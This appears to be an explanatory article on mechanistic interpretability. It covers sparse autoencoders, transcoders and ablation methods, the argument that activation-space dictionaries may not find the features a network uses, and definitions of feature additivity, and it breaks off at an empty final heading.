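# Judging the features found in a neural network by how the rest of the network uses them

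## Activations, feature dictionaries and the reconstruction objective

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained neural networks by describing the computation inside them. A network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors of numbers. Researchers try to break these vectors into meaningful parts, called features, such as one that is large when the text mentions a Polish surname or when the sentence has a plural subject. The common way to find features is to train a second, smaller network that rebuilds the vectors from a large stock of candidate features, using only a few at a time. The result is commonly tested by how close the rebuilt vectors are to the originals. A rival proposal is to test features by how the rest of the network uses them. By this standard, a good set of features lets someone divide the later computation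 into separate parts by feature, so that they can read, swap or remove one feature and predict the effect without reconsidering all the others.

### Layers, the residual stream and superposition

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector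 into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Both parts of a layer add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two sums:

x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer writes available to every later layer unless something deletes it. An activation is the vector the network holds at one point in the stream for one token. The downstream computation is everything the network then does with that vector.

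The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the network's behaviour. Neurons look more promising as units of analysis, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In vision networks, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. In language models that seems to be rare, and a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

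One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons or dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network represented extra features along directions that were no longer at right angles. Each active feature then interferes slightly with its neighbours, but sparse features are seldom active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of interference. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. If large networks work this way, a single neuron responds to a mixture of features, and researchers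 looking for one feature should look for a direction instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find those directions. It has an encoder, which turns the activation x into a long list of mostly zero strengths z, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant offsets. Each column of D is one direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls each learned entry a latent, to distinguish it from the concept a researcher hopes it represents. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*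 (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used a dictionary of 46,080 entries for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second term is the sum of the strengths, weighted by the constant λ. Without the second term, the task would be trivial. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a standard benchmark for SAEs, includes a baseline that rotates the activation onto its principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them). This baseline rebuilds every activation perfectly but uses about as many latents per input as the activation has dimensions, so it doesn't simplify the activation.

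The average number of latents active on an input is called L0. Newer designs control it more directly than a penalty on strengths does. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths and zeroes the others, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every strength below a learned threshold. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which Google released for its Gemma 3 models, have about 16,000 to a million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. McDougall and colleagues trained them on reconstruction, then briefly trained only a few of them further end to end, using an error signal from the network's final output.

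### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the features present at one place in the network, but not how an MLP block turned one set of features into another. The block's many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, make that hard to trace. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the block's input and predicts the block's output. The loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² plus the sparsity penalty, and the trained transcoder can replace the block. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable, so the change of target did not reduce interpretability in this comparison.

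Features also persist across layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features stay in the residual stream for several layers while two successive MLP blocks combine them into a third (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). Separate SAEs at each layer would list 13 features in total, most of them duplicates. Ideally, a crosscoder would list three, because it uses one set of latents for several layers. Its encoder sums contributions from all those layers, and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's activation from the shared latent strengths. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the simpler causal picture probably differs from what the model itself does.

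Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts.

### Removing, patching and attributing

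The simplest way to find out whether a feature matters is to remove it. In an ablation, the experimenter sets one latent to zero, passes the altered reconstruction to the rest of the network and records what changes. Zero can be an unnatural value, so resample ablation instead substitutes values the latent takes elsewhere in the data. The results can depend heavily on which tokens are resampled. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of a GPT-2 SAE by how much damage resampling them did, then checked what share of the top fifty had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. The share was 4% when they resampled at every token and 83% when they resampled only where the latent was already active.

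Patching is a more general method in which the experimenter writes a chosen value into the activation, then runs the rest of the network. The value usually comes from another input. For example, the experimenter might record the strengths of a few latents on a sentence with a plural subject, insert them while the network processes the singular version, and check whether the network now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Interchange interventions are a stricter form of patching in which a stated algorithm predicts each result.

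Attribution estimates each latent's effect on the output without running a separate experiment for each one. It multiplies the latent's strength by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that strength. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the latent's strength, but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, a later neuron below its ReLU threshold has a gradient of zero, so it contributes nothing to the attribution, even if a larger change in the latent would have activated it.

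Dunefsky and colleagues point out that patching and gradient attribution through an MLP block also describe only one input at a time. Patching on one sentence might show that a Polish-surname feature activates some later feature, but English surnames might activate it too, and the Polish-surname feature might not activate it in other sentences. With transcoders, the direct attribution between two latents is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. Only the activation varies with the input, since the dot product is fixed by the trained weights.

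All of these methods need a measure of how much the output has changed. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on Braun and colleagues' evaluation text, and inserting one of their ordinary SAEs, with an L0 of 69.4, raised it by 0.145. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after an intervention by summing p·log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the original probability and q the new one. The loss can stay the same even when the distribution changes. For example, if an intervention changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss is the same whenever the first token is the correct one, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

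Researchers often rescale these numbers. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines loss recovered as 100% when inserting the SAE leaves the loss unchanged and 0% when the SAE does as badly as replacing the whole activation with zeros. The KL score in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the same two endpoints. Zeroing an activation can increase the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. For example, if zeroing adds 10 to the loss, an SAE that adds 0.145 scores 98.6%.

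### A small error in the wrong place

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first is +10 or −10 and the second is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The next layer ignores the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 3 to get the logit for token A against token B. The right token is A when the second coordinate is +1 and B when it is −1, so the network gives the right token a probability of 95.3%.

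An SAE with two latents, no offsets, and one latent active at a time minimizes squared error by pointing the latents along (1, 0) and (−1, 0). It turns (10, 1) into (10, 0). Its squared error is 1 on every input, against a total variance of 101, so it explains 99% of the variance with an L0 of 1. But the next layer now receives a zero, and the prediction is no better than chance. Loss recovered is 0%, because setting the whole activation to zero would raise the loss by the same amount.

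| What the next layer receives for (10, 1) | Squared error | Variance explained | Probability of right token | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the original | 0 | 100% | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 99% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (10, −1) | 4 | 96% | 4.7% | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| (0, 1) | 100 | 1% | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0 |

A dictionary that keeps only the second coordinate scores very poorly on reconstruction error, yet using its reconstructions does not change the network's output. Adding latents would fix the problem in this example, because four latents, one in the direction of each possible point, could reconstruct every point exactly. Dictionaries for language models do not have enough latents to reconstruct every activation exactly.

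Something close to this toy case happens in real networks. A few coordinates of the residual stream can be very large on certain tokens, and Delisle and Tan found that in several models over 93% of the variance at a middle layer lies along one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The same arithmetic applies here. If the main direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error in the other directions by a factor of 1/(1 − w). With w at 100/101 the factor is 101, and for Qwen it is about 890.

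The comparison is limited because attention depends on the dominant direction in these models, and the 33% is a share of variance, which doesn't measure how much of it the later layers need. Rescaling the activations before training also removes most of the distortion, and several released sets of dictionaries show hardly any. But some of the missing part does matter. When Delisle and Tan no longer required the SAE to reconstruct the dominant direction and added it back afterwards, inserting the SAE did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

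Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give a cleaner but much smaller example. They trained a small network to report two independent facts about a string of binary inputs. The easy fact is the value of one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four others is odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its final layer reads both out in the same way. Yet according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy fact accounts for over half the variance in the activations just before that layer, and the hard one for about 5%. With only the top two principal components kept, the network still got the easy fact right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one.

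The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token probabilities far more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance. Most of this gap closed when the random displacements matched the statistics of real activations, though the amount varied by layer. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other errors with realistic statistics. But these realistic errors still change the predictions much more than uniformly random errors of the same length, even though the squared distance is the same for both.

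Measuring a latent's effect on the output can also mislead. In the models where one direction dominates, Delisle and Tan found that an SAE tends to rebuild that direction from dozens of latents that each point partly in other directions, with those other components cancelling out. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and damages the output, so the latent ranks as important, but the damage comes from how the dictionary split up the activation. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no counterpart in a second training run.

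Braun and colleagues concede that if activations consisted of a small, finite set of true features, an SAE trained on squared error would find them without a separate measure of their importance to the network. But when the dictionary has to leave something out, minimising squared error favours keeping whatever is large, regardless of how much the network uses it. This raises the question of whether researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it rebuilds the activation or by how the rest of the network uses its parts.

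## The argument that activations alone do not reveal the features a model uses

In the examples so far, a dictionary fails because its reconstruction leaves out something the later layers need. But a dictionary can rebuild every activation perfectly and still split it into different features from the ones the later layers use. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that this problem affects every method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, principal components and the inspection of single neurons.

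### Features of the activations and features of the model

Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of the vectors at a layer. One way to define them precisely is to find the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. An SAE does something similar when it reconstructs each activation from a few latents.

Features of the model are the variables that the network's computation uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest testing candidate features by drawing a graph with one node per feature and an edge wherever an earlier feature helps to compute a later one. By this test, the features of the model are the ones that make the graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with few edges and separate groups of nodes for circuits that do different things.

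Their argument then runs as follows:

1. To understand how a network works, researchers need the features of the model.
2. Some of the structure in the activations plays no part in the network's computation.
3. Some of the structure in the computation does not show up in the activations of any single layer.
4. So a method that looks only at one layer's activations cannot tell which structure the network uses, and is likely to return features of the activations instead.

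The "cannot tell" part follows logically, because an ordinary SAE's training never involves the later weights. If someone replaced all the later layers, the activations would stay the same and training would produce the same dictionary, but the features the network uses could be completely different. The "likely" part is an empirical guess. Training adjusts the early and late layers together, so a trained network's activations carry some evidence about what the later layers use. The quality of that evidence will vary, and the post's four examples are thought experiments about how it could mislead.

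### Curves in the data

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes 2x + 3y. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on one complicated curve, but the network does not use this fact. An SAE with enough latents would assign its latents to short segments of the curve, because the position along the curve is enough to reconstruct both numbers. A researcher might then conclude that the network keeps track of this position.

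Real data contain far more statistical relationships than a network can learn to use. Activations are transformed inputs, so many of the unused relationships survive in them. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully understanding the activations can be harder than understanding the network. They also report that the features they find with SAEs depend heavily on the SAEs' training data, which is a problem if the aim is to describe the network itself.

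A network might also use a curve but divide it differently than an SAE does. In a second example, the activations lie on a curve in a ten-dimensional space, and an SAE with 500 latents covers it with 500 segments. The later layers use only 100 directions, which divide the curve more coarsely than the SAE along most of its length but more finely along a few crucial stretches. Along most of the curve, several latents therefore have nearly the same effect on the later layers, while in the crucial stretches a single latent covers points that the later layers treat differently. The activations alone do not show which stretches are crucial.

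GPT-2 small encodes each token's position in the text along a curve like this, and SAEs trained on the input to its first layer split the curve into segments. This example does not show whether later layers divide the curve differently.

### Coloured shapes

The third example is the simplest and shows most clearly how sparsity can favour the wrong features. A network represents four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The first coordinate of the activation is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for square and −1 for circle, so a red square is (1, 1) and a blue circle is (−1, −1).

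There are two natural dictionaries with four latents each. The product dictionary has one latent per property: red, blue, square and circle. The composed dictionary has one latent per combination, such as red square. Both rebuild all four activations exactly. Suppose every latent's direction has length 1, so that the SAE cannot avoid the sparsity penalty by pairing small strengths with long directions. The product dictionary then represents a red square with two latents at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. The composed dictionary uses one latent at strength √2, or about 1.41.

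The SAE's loss is therefore lower for the composed dictionary, and it stays lower until the penalty λ reaches about 2.83. At that point the penalty is so large that the loss is lowest for both dictionaries when every latent is off. With λ = 1 and the strengths adjusted to minimise the loss, the product dictionary has a loss of 1.50 per object and the composed dictionary 1.16. A TopK SAE limited to one active latent can rebuild the objects only with the composed dictionary. If it may use two, both dictionaries work, but the composed one needs only one of them and leaves the other free to represent another feature.

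The next layer determines which dictionary matches the network. Suppose that layer has one variable that reads the colour coordinate and another that reads the shape coordinate. The red and blue latents then affect only the colour variable, and the square and circle latents affect only the shape variable, for a total of four edges. Each of the four composed latents affects both variables, for a total of eight edges.

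The next layer could instead have four neurons, one for each combination. The neuron for red squares could compute ReLU(colour + shape − 1), which is 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else. All four product latents change the input to this neuron, because red and square raise it while blue and circle lower it. Only two of the composed latents change it, because the colour and shape coordinates cancel for red circles and blue squares. Across the four neurons, the product dictionary has 16 edges and the composed one has eight.

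| | Product dictionary | Composed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | red, blue, square, circle | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents active per object (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths per object | 2 | 1.41 |
| Edges if the next layer reads colour and shape separately | 4 | 8 |
| Edges if the next layer has a neuron for each combination | 16 | 8 |

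The activations are identical in both cases, so the SAE would learn the composed dictionary in both, but that dictionary would match the network's computation in only one.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a small network on inputs that each contained one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes", at varying strengths. The network stored the two colours as opposite directions and the two shapes as opposite directions at right angles to the colours, as in the coordinates above. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned combinations of a colour and a shape almost every time, across a range of learning rates and sparsity penalties. When three-quarters of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, more of the SAEs learned the colours and shapes separately, but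 still not reliably.

Readers objected that the SAEs had not made an error when every input contained a pair. The activations varied most along the diagonals, and they gave no reason to treat colour and shape as the true features. Anders largely agreed. The objection is a fair defence of the SAE, but it also supports Chughtai and Bushnaq's case, since an SAE cannot identify which features the model uses if the activations it is trained on do not contain that information.

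Sparsity does not always favour composed features. Take two sets of nine elements, with an average of three active in each set at a time. A dictionary with one latent per element has 18 latents, of which 3 + 3 = 6 are active. A dictionary with one latent per pair has 81 latents, of which 3 × 3 = 9 are active. A well-tuned SAE would learn the 18. In general, with a elements active in one set and b in the other, the composed dictionary is sparser only when ab is less than a + b. For whole numbers, this means that one of the sets has just a single element active at a time, as colour and shape both do. (The count assumes that a pair's latent is active whenever both its elements are. Three well-chosen pairs could also cover all six active elements, but an SAE's encoder has no simple way to choose them.)

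This still doesn't show that the network uses the 18 features. Its later layers might need the 81 pairs, for example because they store a separate fact about each. L0 depends on which elements occur together in the data, and in both examples the later layers could use either the individual elements or the pairs.

The size of the dictionary matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses three colours and three shapes, for which the product dictionary needs six latents and the composed one needs nine. With ten properties that each have two values, the numbers are 20 and 1,024. An SAE has to cover the many subjects a language model deals with using a limited number of latents, so it often cannot have one for every combination. The four-latent example is therefore somewhat unrepresentative, because its composed dictionary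 needs no more latents than its product dictionary.

Larger dictionaries should then contain more composed features, and Leask and colleagues found evidence that they do. They took a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, to reconstruct the dictionary's directions. The second SAE represented the latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of latents for scientists, famous people, German things, words starting with a capital E and a few others. Many of these parts resembled latents from a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its latents only partly account for the original ones. The experiment also did not test how GPT-2 uses the original latents, and a network that stores facts about Einstein may well need a feature for him.

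### A layer that computes x²

In the last example, the network itself creates structure that it never uses. An MLP block with ten neurons receives a number x and has to output x². For x between 0 and 10, one good solution is:

output = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9)

This equals x² at every whole number and differs from it by at most 0.25 in between. At x = 3, for example, the first three neurons hold 3, 2 and 1 and the rest hold 0, so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

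The ten neurons form a ten-dimensional activation space, but the output depends on only one direction in it, (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes in the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect. For example, raising the second neuron by 1 and lowering the third by 1 leaves the output the same.

Nothing in the neurons' values alone singles out that direction. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the first neuron's variance is about 270 times the tenth's, so squared error weights the first neuron much more heavily. Yet the output weights the tenth neuron twice as heavily as the first. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect that an SAE or a principal component analysis would return several directions, probably not including the one for x². By contrast, the derivative of the output with respect to the neurons is (1, 2, 2, …, 2) on every input, which gives the direction immediately.

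Anyone studying this block could look at its output weights, so Chughtai and Bushnaq also imagine a block with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average. An SAE trained on the neurons' activations would return many directions that each seem related to some task, because each lies roughly within the ten dimensions that the task occupies. These directions could look fairly interpretable and still have very complicated effects on the next layer.

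The example applies most directly to SAEs trained on a block's neurons. An SAE trained on the block's output would not find the nine unused directions, because the output weights have already removed them. Nobody has shown that language models compute thousands of functions in exactly this way, but it is plausible that when a function needs several neurons, those neurons usually vary in ways that the rest of the network does not use.

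### Evidence from trained networks

Several experiments confirm that a latent's activations can be a poor guide to what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents from a cross-layer transcoder that both respond to the word "green" and promote words related to green. When they asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent connects to later latents for hex colour codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

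They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score was the normalised rank of the right one, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Given examples of text that activated each latent, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding each latent's strongest connections to later latents improved the score to 0.381, but the rankings were still unreliable and ten groups is a small sample.

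*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found a similar split in Google's Gemma 2 models between latents that track patterns in the input and latents that influence the output. Amplifying a latent that tracked the input well but had little influence on the output did not meaningfully change the text. The effect can also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews cases in which steering a model had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs.

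These findings support the claim that activations do not reveal how a model uses a feature, but they do not show that the dictionaries were wrong. The latent for green in hex codes may be a real feature of the model, even though its activations were misleading about its role.

SAEs can also miss features of the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations generated from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

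### Correcting a dictionary with interventions

One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq is that researchers can find unused structure by experiment. In the curve example, they could take x from one input and y from another, which usually moves the activation off the curve. If the output is still 2x + 3y, the network does not rely on the curve. With the coloured shapes, they could strengthen the red-square latent and see whether the next layer's colour and shape variables both change.

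This works in simple cases, but an intervention uses the later layers, so the activations alone are still not enough. The remaining disagreement is about when to use the later layers. Optimists think an ordinary SAE is a good first draft that researchers can correct afterwards. Chughtai and Bushnaq think the main job of a decomposition is to work out the right features from the later computation, so they see little sense in leaving that until the end.

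Checking a feature's effects after finding it is also a fairly weak test. A direction close to one of the model's features will have similar effects, and researchers often don't know exactly what effect to expect. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, against 0.72 for the trained ones, and 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90. An SAE can therefore pass common tests, including one based on interventions, even if training contributed little to its features.

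Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest three ways to bring in the missing information earlier. Researchers could guess the form of the features in advance, but that requires the understanding they hope to get from the features. They could use several layers at once, for example with end-to-end SAEs, which train the dictionary through the rest of the network. Or they could decompose the weights instead of the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted that the basic form of any technique public at the time could handle all their examples. Transcoders and crosscoders use more than one set of activations, but this is not always enough. If an MLP block only rotated the plane containing an unused curve, a transcoder could still split the curve into segments and map each one to its rotated version.

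### Composed features as another level of description

Other critics accept the coloured-shapes example but do not think it matters much. If an SAE finds a red-square latent and a red-circle latent, researchers know that the network represents colour and shape. They can work out the effect of red from the effects of both latents, since every red object is either a square or a circle. On this view, both dictionaries describe the same computation, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

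This is convincing with four objects, but it gets harder as the number of properties grows. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, a composed dictionary has 1,000 latents, 100 of which represent red objects. To learn that the next layer treats colour separately, someone would have to compare all 100 and notice that they share an effect.

A composed dictionary can also fail on new combinations. If the data contain no blue circles, the SAE may learn only the other three latents, and no sum of these with positive strengths gives the blue circle's (−1, −1). The product dictionary can still represent a blue circle and correctly predicts how the next layer will respond.

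Another problem with the defence is that it would apply equally to single neurons. Together, neurons represent the activation exactly, and any linear feature is a combination of them. Yet researchers turned to SAEs because neurons were hard to understand. The critics can answer that "red square" already means something to a person, while a typical neuron does not. That makes the feature easier to name, which is an advantage, but the network may still not use it.

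A more moderate view places features on a spectrum. At one end, each feature stands for a single memorised example. In the middle, features divide the inputs into cases that the network handles in similar ways. At the other end, features are the true primitives, the variables of the algorithm the network runs. For twenty pictures of coloured shapes, there could be one feature for each picture, four for the combinations of colour and shape, or two for colour and shape separately. As its dictionary grows, an SAE might move from the two separate features towards one for each picture.

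Each level of description can be useful. If researchers can confirm that a network behaves consistently within each of the four cases, they can test it on four cases instead of every possible picture. A list of memorised examples can even be the right description of the computation, since a network that correctly outputs celebrities' birthdays probably has to store them one by one. But a description by cases may predict the network's behaviour well on the inputs researchers checked and badly on others.

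It is also hard to know when someone has reached the true primitives. The clearest examples so far come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, and even there the explanation can change. Researchers first described the MLP block in one network for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) as multiplying sines and cosines. A later hypothesis was that it multiplied them by subtracting approximate squares, and further work found that it was approximating an integral.

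A network may not have a single best set of features. Suppose it represents 1,000 animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit looks up facts about elephants, while another uses size for both animals and houses. The size circuit could have 1,000 edges if the dictionary consists of animals, and the elephant circuit could have fifty if it consists of attributes. Including both sets of features at full strength would count everything in the activation twice.

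Counting edges alone cannot settle all of these cases. Treating each layer's whole activation as one feature would give a graph with very few edges, but it would explain nothing. This is presumably why Chughtai and Bushnaq also ask for separate modules, though they do not define how separate the modules must be. To compare dictionaries properly, researchers need to specify which features each later variable may depend on and what should happen to that variable when one of those features changes.

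## What it means for a computation to factorize over features

Researchers use the word "factorizes" for at least three different properties of a computation:

- Separable reading: each later variable depends on only one feature, or a few, and someone can change each feature without disturbing the others.
- Additive effects: changing several features together has the same effect as the sum of changing each one alone.
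- Sparse interaction between layers: a graph that joins each feature to the later features it helps to compute has few edges.

Even in tiny examples, a description can have some of the three properties without the others. People often treat the three as one, perhaps because a description with all of them would be very convenient.

### Colour, shape and a red-square detector

In the coloured shapes example, the two features are colour and shape. The next layer could have a red-square neuron, ReLU(colour + shape − 1), which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects.

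Suppose we replace the colour coordinate in the activation for a red square with the one from a blue circle, and leave the shape coordinate alone. The neuron then outputs 0, as it does for any blue square. So colour and shape can be changed separately, and the neuron has only two incoming edges, but their effects on it are not additive. Changing red to blue lowers the output by 1 if the object is a square and does nothing if it is a circle, so no single number describes the effect of colour.

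A stricter kind of separable reading would let each later variable depend on only one feature, which does imply that the features have additive effects on those variables. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for smooth functions that turn a few hidden variables into an image. If each pixel depends on only one group of variables at a time, the image is a sum of one function per group. The converse is false, because a pixel can be a sum of contributions from several groups.

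The strict version rules out the red-square neuron and every other variable that combines information, but a useful network needs many such variables. Even if the next layer uses colour and shape separately, the layer after it can combine them. Anyone who claims that effects are additive therefore has to specify which output they mean.

Effects can also be additive in a dense graph. Suppose a layer has 100 variables, each a weighted sum of the same 100 features. The features' joint effects are exactly the sums of their separate effects, but the graph has 10,000 edges.

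A graph can also be sparse even if we can't change its features separately. In the composed dictionary, only the red-square and blue-circle latents affect the red-square neuron. These two latents point in opposite directions, so switching both on at equal strength gives (0, 0), the same activation as switching both off.

| Later computation and features | Separately changeable | Additive effects | Edges |
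|---|---|---|---|
| One variable for colour and one for shape | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Red-square neuron, with colour and shape as features | Yes | No | 2 |
| 100 variables that each sum 100 features | Yes | Yes | 10,000 |
| Red-square neuron, with composed latents | No | No | 2 |

The properties are easy to confuse in practice. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) first defines non-additivity as the error that remains when a sum of single-feature functions replaces a layer. To calculate it for an MLP block, the paper assigns each neuron to the feature that contributes most to its input and counts the contributions of all other features as interaction. A neuron that simply added two features would then show a lot of interaction even though their effects on it were additive, so the measure is closer to a count of how many features contribute to each neuron.

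An SAE's decoder can also cause confusion because it is itself additive. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that features are only interpretable if people can understand them one at a time. A dictionary of 46,080 latents has over a billion pairs, too many to study individually. The paper calls the required property independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. It notes that any linear decoder has this property. But a linear decoder only guarantees that the features' contributions to the activation add up. Their effects on the output may not, because the later layers are nonlinear.

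### The output as a function of the features kept

To measure whether effects add up, researchers need to define the effect of a set of features. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) do this for one input at a time in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They select the features that are most active on the input, usually 16 of them. For any subset S of these features, they subtract the contributions of the selected features outside S from the activation. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so keeping all the selected features gives the original activation. They then run the rest of the network and record one number, g(S), such as the difference between two logits.

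Any such function has an exact expansion:

g(S) = c + Σ cᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖ + …

The sums run over the single features, pairs, triples and larger groups in S. The constant c is the output with none of the selected features present, and each other coefficient is the part of the output that smaller groups do not already account for. These coefficients are the Möbius transform of g, and 16 features give 65,536 of them. Effects are additive when the coefficient for every group of two or more features is zero.

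With two features, the coefficient for the pair is the pairwise difference:

g(both) − g(first) − g(second) + g(neither)

Suppose a logit is 0 with neither feature, 1 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second and 3 with both. The separate effects add up to 1.5 and the joint effect is 3, so the interaction is the difference, 1.5.

AND, OR and XOR are useful test cases with two features. AND is 1 only when both features are present, OR is 1 when at least one is, and XOR is 1 when exactly one is. Their pairwise differences are 1, −1 and −2. AND is a purely conjunctive interaction, since neither feature has any effect without the other. A positive difference alone doesn't show that an interaction is purely conjunctive, because in the logit example the difference was positive but each feature also had an effect alone.

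With more than two features, the pairwise difference depends on which of the others are present. In a three-way AND, the pairwise difference between two features is 0 if the third is absent and 1 if it is present. Adding the two features to an empty starting point therefore shows no interaction between them, while removing them from the full activation shows a strong one. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) treats these as two different summaries of the same function.

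The starting point matters for single features too. With a two-way AND, removing either feature from the full activation lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2 even though removing both lowers it by only 1. With an OR, removing either feature alone does nothing, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

When features have continuous strengths, the mixed second derivative takes the place of the pairwise difference. It measures how quickly the effect of one feature changes with the strength of another. Lachapelle and colleagues show that a smooth function is additive across groups of variables exactly when this derivative is zero for every pair of variables from different groups.

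### The additivity residual

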